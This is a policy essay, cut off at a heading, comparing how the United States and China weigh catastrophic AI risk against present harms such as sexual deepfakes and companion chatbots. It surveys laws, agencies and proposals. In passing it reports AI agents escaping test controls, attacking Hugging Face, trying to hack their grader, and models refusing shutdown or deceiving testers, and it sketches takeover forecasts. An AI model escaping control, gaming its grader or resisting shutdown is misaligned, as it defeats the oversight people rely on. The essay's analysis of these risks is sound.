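# Catastrophic risk and everyday harm in US and Chinese AI policy: how each country ranks them and what follows for cooperation

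## The two kinds of harm and who makes AI rules in Washington and Beijing

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) for two broad reasons. They want to prevent rare disasters from the most capable systems, and they want to stop harm that AI is already doing to people, such as fake sexual images of schoolgirls or chatbots that lonely children come to depend on. Money, staff and political attention are limited, so every government ranks these goals, if only implicitly. The American and Chinese rankings matter to other countries too, because most of the companies that train the strongest models are in the United States or China.

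### Frontier risk and near-term harm

Frontier risk is the chance that the most capable AI systems cause very large harm, through misuse or because people lose control of them. Frontier developers are the companies that train these systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek in China. The standard example of misuse is building biological weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help a novice build such a weapon, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

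Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. That has not happened on a catastrophic scale, but smaller breaches have been documented. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), by an expert group with one leader in Beijing and one in Cambridge, cites cases that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026. During testing, an OpenAI model got around its controls and affected real infrastructure. Anthropic's models reached outside systems through misconfigured test environments.

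Near-term harm is harm that AI is already doing to identifiable people, for example through sexual deepfakes. A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. Schools have reported pupils using "nudify" apps on classmates, mostly girls.

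Companion chatbots, AI services designed for sustained emotional conversation, are the other example. They have tens of millions of users. Some have become dependent or delusional, and some people have killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots. Investigations were still under way when the report came out, so it was unclear how far the software was to blame.

Harms that are already happening are not necessarily well measured. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collects press reports of AI incidents and hazards. It counted about 2,700 for 2024 and 4,600 for 2025, and the 2026 count passed the 2025 total by the end of August. But as the World Internet Conference points out, a count of news stories also rises when journalists pay more attention or the collection method changes. Victims of fraud and sexual abuse also often keep quiet. By contrast, the evidence on frontier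 risk comes mostly from laboratory tests of what models can do and from expert judgement.

The line between the two kinds of harm blurs because it combines how soon a harm occurs with how big it is. The World Internet Conference's experts score urgency and potential consequences separately, and a harm can score high on both. They judge urgency by whether the harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how long anyone has to intervene. They judge potential consequences by the harm's reach, its duration and whether the damage can be undone.

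Fraud and cyberattacks can fall under both kinds of harm. Criminals already clone voices to talk executives into transferring millions, and since April 2025 the FBI has recorded campaigns in which AI-generated voices impersonate senior US officials to get at accounts and money. These crimes have identifiable victims today. But the skill that lets a model find a flaw in one firm's software would also let it find flaws in a bank network or a power grid. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a Chinese document discussed further below, describes a risk that doesn't require a criminal. An AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) might break rules in pursuit of a legitimate task, attack other systems on its own initiative and cause widespread incidents without warning. A workable rule is to call an attack a near-term harm when the concern is its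 present victims, and a frontier risk when the concern is damage to critical infrastructure or to a whole sector at once, though some cases will still fall under both.

### Misuse, malfunction and systemic risk

Bengio's group sorts risks by how the harm comes about. Misuse covers people who deliberately use AI to hurt others. Malfunction covers systems that fail or behave in unexpected ways, and systemic risk arises from widespread use across society, whether or not anyone meant harm or any system broke. The grouping cuts across the split between frontier and near-term:

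| Harm | How it comes about | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes, including AI-made sexual images of children | Misuse | Near-term |
| A child's emotional dependence on a companion chatbot | Systemic | Near-term |
| Help with a biological weapon | Misuse | Frontier |
| Loss of control | Malfunction | Frontier |
| AI-run fraud and cyberattacks | Misuse | Both |

Child safety is hard to place in a single category. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), by the deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, applies the grouping to US-China talks and puts the protection of children under systemic risk. That category fits dependence on chatbots, but a classmate using a nudify app is misuse, and a chatbot that gives a suicidal teenager dangerous advice could reasonably count as a malfunction. The *International AI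 Safety Report 2026* states that its categories are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive". The distinction still matters in practice because a law against misuse punishes the person who made the image, while a law against dependence has to change the product.

Chinese officials sort risks differently. TC260's framework divides them into risks inherent in the technology (in models, algorithms, data and computing infrastructure), risks in its application, and derivative risks to society, which include escape from human control. Models that refuse to shut down or deceive their testers fall in the first group. Officials in Washington and Beijing can therefore discuss the same incident under different headings.

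### Four ways to measure a government's priorities

At least four kinds of evidence can show which harm a government puts first: what its leaders say, which rules bind companies, what its officials enforce, and what its diplomats raise with other countries.

Speeches are the quickest to change and require the least commitment. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that when the White House unveiled an agreement with AI companies on 29 September 2026, the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. That July, Xi Jinping, China's president, had devoted one of the four parts of a keynote speech in Shanghai to AI safety. Neither the vice president's remarks nor Xi's speech obliged companies to do anything.

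Binding rules are better evidence of how a country ranks harms, because they place burdens on companies. But they lag, because a statute reflects the concerns of the year legislators passed it. A country may also have no AI rule for a harm only because an older law already covers it, as fraud laws cover fraud committed with an AI model.

Enforcement can be weaker or stronger than the written rules suggest. An agency may lack the staff to apply a strict law, or it may use a general power that doesn't mention AI harm and so wouldn't appear in a count of AI safety statutes. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department used export-control rules to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, citing the risk that adversaries would strip away its safeguards.

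Diplomacy is the hardest of the four to interpret, because each side chooses subjects partly by what the other will agree to discuss. Xiao suggests that systemic risks, including children's safety, may be the easiest place for Washington and Beijing to show goodwill because they are the least politically sensitive. If the two governments took that advice, child protection would move up the agenda because it is easy to discuss, and its place there would not show that either government ranks it first.

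The four measures can also conflict because different people control them. A president gives the speech, a legislature passes the law, an agency or court applies it, and a foreign ministry or treasury runs the talks.

### Binding rules, voluntary rules, preemption and filing

A binding rule is one that an agency or a court can punish a company for breaking. A voluntary rule depends on the company's agreement, which it can refuse or withdraw. The September agreement between the White House and the frontier developers is voluntary but sets deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, describes it as "nonbinding" and gives the end of December as the deadline for hiring external safety auditors. Companies may still feel pressure to accept a voluntary rule, because they know that the same government can restrict their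 exports.

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. In the United States, both the federal government and the states can legislate on AI, but a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. Preemption normally requires an act of Congress or a regulation that such an act authorises. A president can order federal agencies to challenge state laws but cannot repeal them by decree. A federal AI statute that displaces state laws may add protection or remove it, depending on what it puts in their place.

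Filing is China's central tool for regulating AI. A provider registers its algorithm or AI service with the regulator, usually along with a safety assessment. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 analysis of both countries' agencies, describes filing as in practice the main clearance that a public generative AI service needs. US federal policy has no equivalent. Caixin Global, a Chinese business news outlet, notes that Washington has avoided mandatory filing, licensing and approval before release, and relies on voluntary cooperation with developers.

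### Washington

Congress can pass a national AI law, decide whether it preempts state laws, and set the budgets of the agencies that apply it. Without such a law, the White House works through executive orders, which direct federal agencies, and through agreements with companies. A June 2026 order set up a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of the most advanced models and invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that officials finished the testing framework in August but had not released it to the public. This secrecy makes it harder to compare American rules with Chinese ones.

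Since October a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force has coordinated the work. "Super intelligence" has been the Trump administration's official term since September 2026 for all AI, not only for systems smarter than people. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) named the task force's heads as the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). This unusual pairing of an intelligence chief and a consumer-protection official brings together people responsible for each kind of harm. The task force has to reconcile what *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) calls "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

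The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices and enforces the federal law on children's online privacy. It can use those powers to investigate a chatbot company without a new AI law.

The Commerce Department administers binding export controls and also runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which has more experience of testing frontier models than any other part of the government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all voluntarily agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models, but it issues no licences and cannot stop a release. In April the White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days because of a past job at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the center to pause publication of its evaluations. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing research, and its staff were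 reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Much of the binding law comes from the states. Many regulate chatbots used by minors or for mental health, and California and New York require frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks. State attorneys general enforce these laws and can also sue under consumer-protection law. Courts decide those cases and the suits that families bring. They also decide whether a state law violates free-speech rights or whether federal law preempts it, so a state law may not last after it is signed.

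### Beijing

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and content regulator, leads on most AI rules. It runs the filing system and requires security assessments from developers of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Its position in the Communist Party gives it more weight than an ordinary regulator. It sits under a party commission on cyberspace whose members include Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's propaganda department. Because of these ties, Asia Society expects warnings about AI that pass through the CAC to reach the top leadership quickly.

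Other ministries are responsible for parts of AI policy. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards, and the Ministry of Science and Technology funds research. The Ministry of Public Security investigates cybercrime and supervises how companies protect their networks. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs represents China in international AI talks, but it lacks the rank and technical staff to direct the other ministries.

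TC260, the national standards committee on cybersecurity, turns general rules into technical tests. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it China's most influential AI standards body. It has issued a version of its safety framework every September since 2024. It drew up the third under the CAC's guidance, according to a notice from the state news agency Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework is advisory, and the law firm Haynes Boone described the 2024 version as non-binding in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*. The current text is therefore better evidence of what officials worry about than of what companies must do.

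### Those who can test and those who can regulate

Asia Society finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals, meaning that the people who know how to evaluate a frontier model rarely have the power to act on the result. In Washington, the testers at CAISI lack authority, and the security agencies that have it were not built to study how models behave. The Department of Energy is a partial exception. Its nuclear security arm and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024, but only for nuclear and radiological dangers. Xiao uses the same phrase for a wider gap between governments and the companies and universities that have most of the knowledge. Both descriptions seem right, and the second gap is probably harder to close, because a ministry can reorganise itself more easily than it can hire away a laboratory's staff.

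The American half of this account is dated. CAISI's staff now report to the White House, so their findings can reach people with power more directly. The change also makes those findings harder for outsiders to trust, particularly while none are published.

In China the regulator, the CAC, has more power, but the specialists work elsewhere. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese experts present abroad as the country's counterpart to bodies like CAISI, is a network of institutions and does no testing itself. Some of its members, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, do run tests, but they cannot hold back a product as the CAC can. A company can complete its filing with the CAC without showing any specialist in biological misuse or loss of control what its model can do.

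## The case for putting catastrophic risk first

The American case for ranking frontier risk first begins with the concern that a catastrophe may do irreversible harm before society can learn from it. When a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous advice, a regulator can order the company to change it, which makes later users safer. Near-term harm can be irreversible too, since some of the people already hurt will not recover, but society can learn from the early cases. An engineered epidemic might kill millions of people the first time, and an AI system outside human control might leave nobody able to use what was learned.

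Supporters conclude that the rules have to exist before a catastrophe happens. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complains in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that legislation moves very slowly while AI advances "at a lightning pace".

The threat of lawsuits is not enough to prevent catastrophe. A company can lose no more than it is worth, so liability beyond that amount gives it no further reason to be careful. A developer worth $100 billion, for example, loses the same $100 billion whether the harm comes to $200 billion or $2 trillion, and damages cannot bring back the dead. Amodei, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), wants careless companies to stay liable even when they have complied with AI regulation, but rejects the idea that liability alone can ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees, though he criticises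 much else in Amodei's essay.

Groups outside the AI companies share these views. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, the Institute for Family Studies and others asked for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). Several signatories are better known for their work on consumers and families, and the letter lists rules on chatbots and children among the other measures that deserve Congress's attention.

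### Amodei's proposal to slow down

The most discussed version of the argument in 2026 came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a company that the rules would bind. Anthropic had supported state laws that make developers publish their safety practices. By June, in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it considered transparency insufficient and wanted governments to do more. In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for companies to improve their models more slowly.

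Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that since about the summer of 2026, AI has sped up its own development by helping to build the next generation of models, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that summer's most serious incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attacks had nothing to do with the agents' task, and the agents also tried to hack the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

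People who put catastrophe first have come to support slowing down by different routes. Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter in March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. If Amodei is right, the value of a delay depends on what researchers do with it.

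The September plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development. They would need government help to do this because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, to the extent that their compliance can be verified.

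In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) gives the details. Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control dangers, and the government could block a release or even a training run. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.

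The remaining two principles concern speed. A waiting period would keep a much more capable model from immediately working on its successors, and another rule would moderate the pace of the whole industry. Amodei wants compulsory rules because he thinks one company's defection is enough to endanger the public, however careful the others are. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day waiting period and postponed training its next model from November to January. Both steps are modest, and the company can reverse them at any time.

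### Expected loss and the guess inside it

Underneath these proposals is a calculation that supporters often leave implicit. To find the expected loss from a risk, multiply its probability by its size. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that frontier AI brings a 0.1% chance each year of an event that kills 10 million people:

0.001 × 10,000,000 = 10,000 expected deaths a year

Suppose also that some everyday use of AI kills 3,000 people every year, another invented figure. Frontier risk then ranks first because its average yearly death toll is more than three times as high, even though it kills nobody in 999 years out of 1,000. A sensible person can therefore worry most about something that has never happened.

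The weakness is the 0.1%. The table keeps the 10 million deaths fixed and changes only the guessed probability.

| Guessed chance per year | Expected deaths per year | Rank against 3,000 certain deaths | Chance of 30 years with no event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | First | 74% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | First | 97% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | Second | 99.7% |

Dividing the guess by ten reverses the ranking. Experience won't correct the guess soon, as the last column shows. Thirty years without a catastrophe are almost as likely if the risk is 0.1% as if it is 0.01%, so they would barely help anyone choose between the two. AI is also changing so fast that thirty years of data about today's models would be of little use anyway.

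Real guesses differ by far more than a factor of ten. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports an exchange that followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher. Coxon said that the people building these systems believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. That is roughly 1% a year, ten times the invented figure, for an outcome some 800 times as large. For anyone who accepts Hubinger's estimate, no everyday harm comes close, but there is no record of past cases to check it against.

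The size of a risk is also a poor guide to where a rule would do the most good. Audits of frontier developers that cut the invented risk by a tenth would save 1,000 expected lives a year, while a law that halved the 3,000 certain deaths would save 1,500. Supporters of frontier rules therefore need to show both that the danger is large and that the rules work, and there is little evidence that they work.

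Supporters reasonably reply that expected deaths understate the harm they fear. Ten million deaths in one event would overwhelm hospitals and governments, while the same number spread over a century would not, and extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. These points strengthen the case at any given probability of catastrophe, but they don't help estimate that probability.

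### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, was the first state law on frontier risk, and New York followed with the RAISE Act. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies Illinois as the third state with such a law. The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, draws heavily on the state laws.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
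|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Threshold for the heavier duties | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, within three years |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
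| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation per day |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Not enacted |

SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes this as a company-wide plan for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including how the company protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. The company must follow its plan. California sets no maximum level of risk, so a developer with a vague framework has less to fear from the law than one that makes precise promises and breaks them.

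California counts an event as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. New York and the FRONTIER Act use the same figures. This threshold is far below the millions of deaths cited in most arguments for these laws, but the definition is otherwise narrow. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have helped with a weapon, committed a serious crime such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. Sixty suicides in separate homes would not qualify, even if the same companion chatbot contributed to all of them. The definition therefore ranks catastrophic risk above everyday harm, because it excludes deaths that happen one at a time.

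The penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that only just meets California's revenue threshold, and it is negligible for the largest developers. But the attorney general can seek penalties for several violations, and a public case would also drive away customers and staff, so the deterrent is probably greater than that of the fine alone.

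New York cannot have enforced its law yet. California is still deciding how to implement SB 53 a year after its passage, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects those decisions to influence other governments. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, California has also begun to consider going beyond disclosure, publishing recommendations in November for baseline safety standards that the state itself would set. Until lawmakers adopt those recommendations, companies write the standards that SB 53 holds them to.

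### Proposals in Congress

Federal proposals would let officials stop a dangerous model, a power that neither California nor New York has. The most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July with four colleagues, two from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

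Larger companies have more duties. Everyone who trains a model above the computing threshold must publish a report with each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. A developer that also meets the revenue and spending thresholds in the table must publish a safety framework, comply with it and pay for an annual independent audit. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the company, and the fee may not depend on the findings.

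The top tier covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each must hire a licensed "independent verification organisation", which would judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate. SB 53 leaves that judgement to the company, and an audit checks only whether a company kept its own promises.

To make that judgement, the verifier would need a definition of "adequate". Under the U.S. House of Representatives' text, precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This writes the expected-loss calculation into law, and it has the same weakness. Two honest verifiers whose guesses differ by a factor of ten could reach opposite verdicts on the same model. ARI objects that the bill leaves the first decision to release a risky model with the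 developer, which has a strong incentive to conclude that the benefits outweigh the risk.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only after a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Ignoring an order could cost the company $10 million a day.

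No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds, which would give companies some protection from improvised interventions. But the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk only as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending", and Bureau of AI warns that emergency powers need clear triggers. An official who acts early may be unable to defend the order at the hearing, but waiting for certainty will mean acting too late.

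The bill's timetable is slow by its supporters' standards. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have a year from the first licence to hire a verifier. Even if the government issued that licence on the day the rules were due, the hiring deadline would fall about 18 months after enactment, while Amodei's September warning was about the next 6 to 12 months.

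The bill would also preempt new state duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports, while leaving laws that protect minors in place. The sponsors name SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. ARI dislikes that the provision has no end date. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, so even people who agree on the danger disagree about whether the federal government or the states should have final authority.

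Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of a SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Their proposal is only an outline, so it is at an earlier stage than H.R. 9925.

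Republican majority leader John Thune, commerce committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate Senate draft, according to a Reuters account relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophe. The government could block an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. By mid-September the senators had not published a text or settled how far the blocking power would go or who would run the tests.

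Democrats take control of both chambers in January, which improves the chances of a bill reaching a vote. But Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to work with Democrats.

### Is the danger speculative?

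Critics object that governments should not burden an industry to prevent something that has never happened. They have a point about the evidence, since the Hugging Face incident did little damage and a takeover of the internet is Amodei's forecast. He offers no calculation to support his estimate of 6 to 12 months. But the forecast can be tested, because he will have been wrong about the pace if no swarm is capable of such an attack by September 2027.

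Supporters can answer the demand for proof by pointing to warning signs that people can observe. Testers can measure whether a model helps a novice with a biological weapon, and investigators can establish what a swarm of agents did. AI agents have now attacked outside targets on their own initiative, which was a hypothetical worry a few years ago. Supporters often reply instead that waiting for proof means waiting for the catastrophe. That argument is weaker because, on its own, it would justify rules against any disaster that someone can imagine.

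Mowshowitz criticizes Amodei from the opposite side, for asserting without much argument that good choices can make the risks very small. If Amodei is wrong about this, careful testing and a modest slowdown will not be enough.

Uncertainty about the risk matters more for some rules than for others. Incident reports put little burden on a developer and produce the evidence that sceptics say is missing, so a person who thinks the risk is 0.01% a year can reasonably support them. A limit on the pace of progress could delay new medicines and other benefits, so it is much harder to justify when the risk estimate is a guess. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* says the biggest question in the pacing debate is whether to curb AI's role in designing better AI, and the objection that the risk is too uncertain is strongest against that kind of limit.

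### Do safety rules favour a few rich companies?

Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than new ones can, so heavy rules may protect the firms already ahead. Trent writes that the word "frontier" in Amodei's essay "functions like a moat". Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow, and that it was preparing to go public when the essay appeared.

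The bill's sponsors answer that small firms are exempt. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Obernolte describes oversight that concentrates on the largest developers and the most advanced models. The thresholds fit that description, since a start-up that adapts someone else's model will rarely use enough computing power to meet them, and only a handful of companies in the world spend $10 billion on AI in three years. The moat argument looks weak for audits and verification because the incumbents bear the costs.

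The exemptions would also let a laboratory that spends billions on training but sells almost nothing escape the framework and audit duties, which apply only to developers that exceed both the spending and revenue thresholds. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, a company might use less computing power to build a model as dangerous as those the law covers, and so fall outside the law altogether.

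The moat objection is stronger against limits on speed, because if every company has to slow down together, the leader keeps its lead. Amodei presents it as a benefit that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He means that no careful company would fall behind a reckless one, but a company in fourth place could fairly read the phrase as a promise that the ranking will not change.

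None of this shows whether the danger is real, since a company can profit from a true warning. But it is a good reason to keep the companies from writing the rules. Karpf thinks an unregulated race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes and objects to letting the industry police itself. The groups that signed the letter to the Senate also want standards set by the government and auditors the companies don't control.

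## The case for putting children and deepfake victims first

People who put near-term harm first begin with identifiable victims who can testify. Supporters of frontier rules have no comparable witnesses. Schools already deal with boys who use apps to undress photographs of classmates, so nobody has to estimate the probability of that harm. *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) describes parents at a Senate committee session in August who held up pictures of their dead children and blamed social media and AI chatbots for the deaths.

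Some politicians explicitly put children first. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told a rally of parents in May, "If we do nothing else in Washington, we need to be protecting our kids," according to The Washington Times (2026). Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wants companies to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general from both parties also warned AI companies that they would have to answer for knowingly harming children with their products.

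The remedies are also familiar. American law has long held manufacturers responsible for foreseeable injuries, and it already requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting a young child's data. Applying these rules to chatbots raises hard questions, but probably fewer than deciding when a frontier model is safe enough to release. Officials can also learn within months whether platforms are removing images, but they may wait decades for a comparable test of frontier rules.

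Votes in Congress suggest that the public agrees. The Senate passed an earlier Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) by 91 to 3, and the current version has 75 cosponsors, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* (2026). But the earlier bill stalled in the House. Nearly everyone supports protecting children, but people disagree about what companies should have to do.

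### Counting AI-made sexual images

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse images online and gets them removed, identified 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. In the United States, companies report such material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which received about 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025.

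The American figures are less alarming than they look, because most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found existing abuse images in data it collected for training AI. Those reports don't show how many new images people made with AI. The British count is better evidence of a rise, though it also depends on where the charity's analysts look.

Figures for adults are scarcer. The ten-country survey on AI-made intimate images could count only people who knew such images of them existed, and some victims never find out.

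### How the Take It Down Act works

The main federal law on these images is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025 after Melania Trump campaigned for it. It creates a crime and a removal duty. The crime, as My Privacy Blog summarises it, is knowingly publishing intimate images of someone without consent, whether real or AI-made. The maximum prison term is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Someone who makes a fake but shows it to nobody does not commit this offence.

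The removal duty falls on platforms that host material posted by users, such as social networks, messaging apps and games. It begins when a victim, or someone acting for the victim, sends the platform a request. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists what the request must contain:

- a signature, which can be electronic
- enough information for the platform to find the image
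- a short statement of good-faith belief that the subject did not consent
- contact details

The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies, though Orrick notes that parts of this duty remain uncertain. A cropped or recoloured version may not count as identical, so a victim may have to send a new request for each variant. The deadline also leaves the platform little time to check whether a request is honest, and deleting a lawful picture is safer for the platform than missing the deadline.

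If a platform ignores a victim's request, the victim cannot sue it under the Act but can complain to the FTC, which can seek up to $53,088 per violation. If a court counted each ignored request as a separate violation, the maximum penalty for 19 of them would exceed the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

### Enforcement since May 2026

Platforms had a year to prepare for the duty, which took effect on 19 May 2026. The week before, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and X, to remind them of the deadline. When the duty took effect, the FTC (2026) opened a complaints website, TakeItDown.ftc.gov.

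Within days, the FTC also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools. The agency faulted them for giving victims no way to request removal, but did not object to the tools themselves. A company could apparently satisfy the FTC by adding a request form and keep offering its tool. The FTC told the companies that the letters were not a formal finding that they had broken the law.

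The Justice Department has gone further in at least one case. In June it seized websites that published fake nude images and videos of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). Seizing a site removes everything on it at once, without a separate request from each victim.

In September the FTC was still encouraging complaints (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). By early December it appears not to have sued or fined anyone over the removal duty. Six months is not long for a federal investigation, and some platforms may be complying because of the threat of enforcement. But the FTC has not published removal rates that would show whether they are complying, which weakens the claim that this kind of law is easy to check.

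### Grok and the limits of removal

The best-known recent case came before the removal duty took effect. Around the turn of the year, users of the social network X got Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real people, including children, to show them in bikinis or otherwise undressed. Masnick recounts on the technology site Techdirt that Musk replied "perfect" to a picture of himself in a bikini. As criticism grew, Musk warned that people who misused Grok would "suffer consequences".

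Within weeks, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations into X. California's attorney general began investigating xAI. The FTC could not enforce the Act's removal duty for another four months. The duty might not have helped much anyway, since the Act covers nudity and sexual acts, and many of the pictures showed people in swimwear.

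Later disputes have been about whether to blame the user or the company that supplies the tool. Police have arrested several people for making child abuse images with Grok, in some cases after X reported them. Some people are suing xAI over images made without their consent, and in July xAI sued a user. A removal law does not settle this question because it applies only once an image is on a platform.

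Minnesota banned nudification technology itself, and xAI sued in July to block the law. Masnick thinks people should shun both the apps and those who use them, but considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. If the courts agree, victims in Minnesota will not get the protection they waited for.

The DEFIANCE Act would instead let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible for them. The Senate passed it without objection in January, during the Grok scandal, but the House has not. In June, Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, filed it as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026). It will lapse with this Congress unless the final defence bill includes it or the House passes it separately. Even if it becomes law, victims would gain little from suing an anonymous stranger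 or a 15-year-old with no money.

### The KIDS Act

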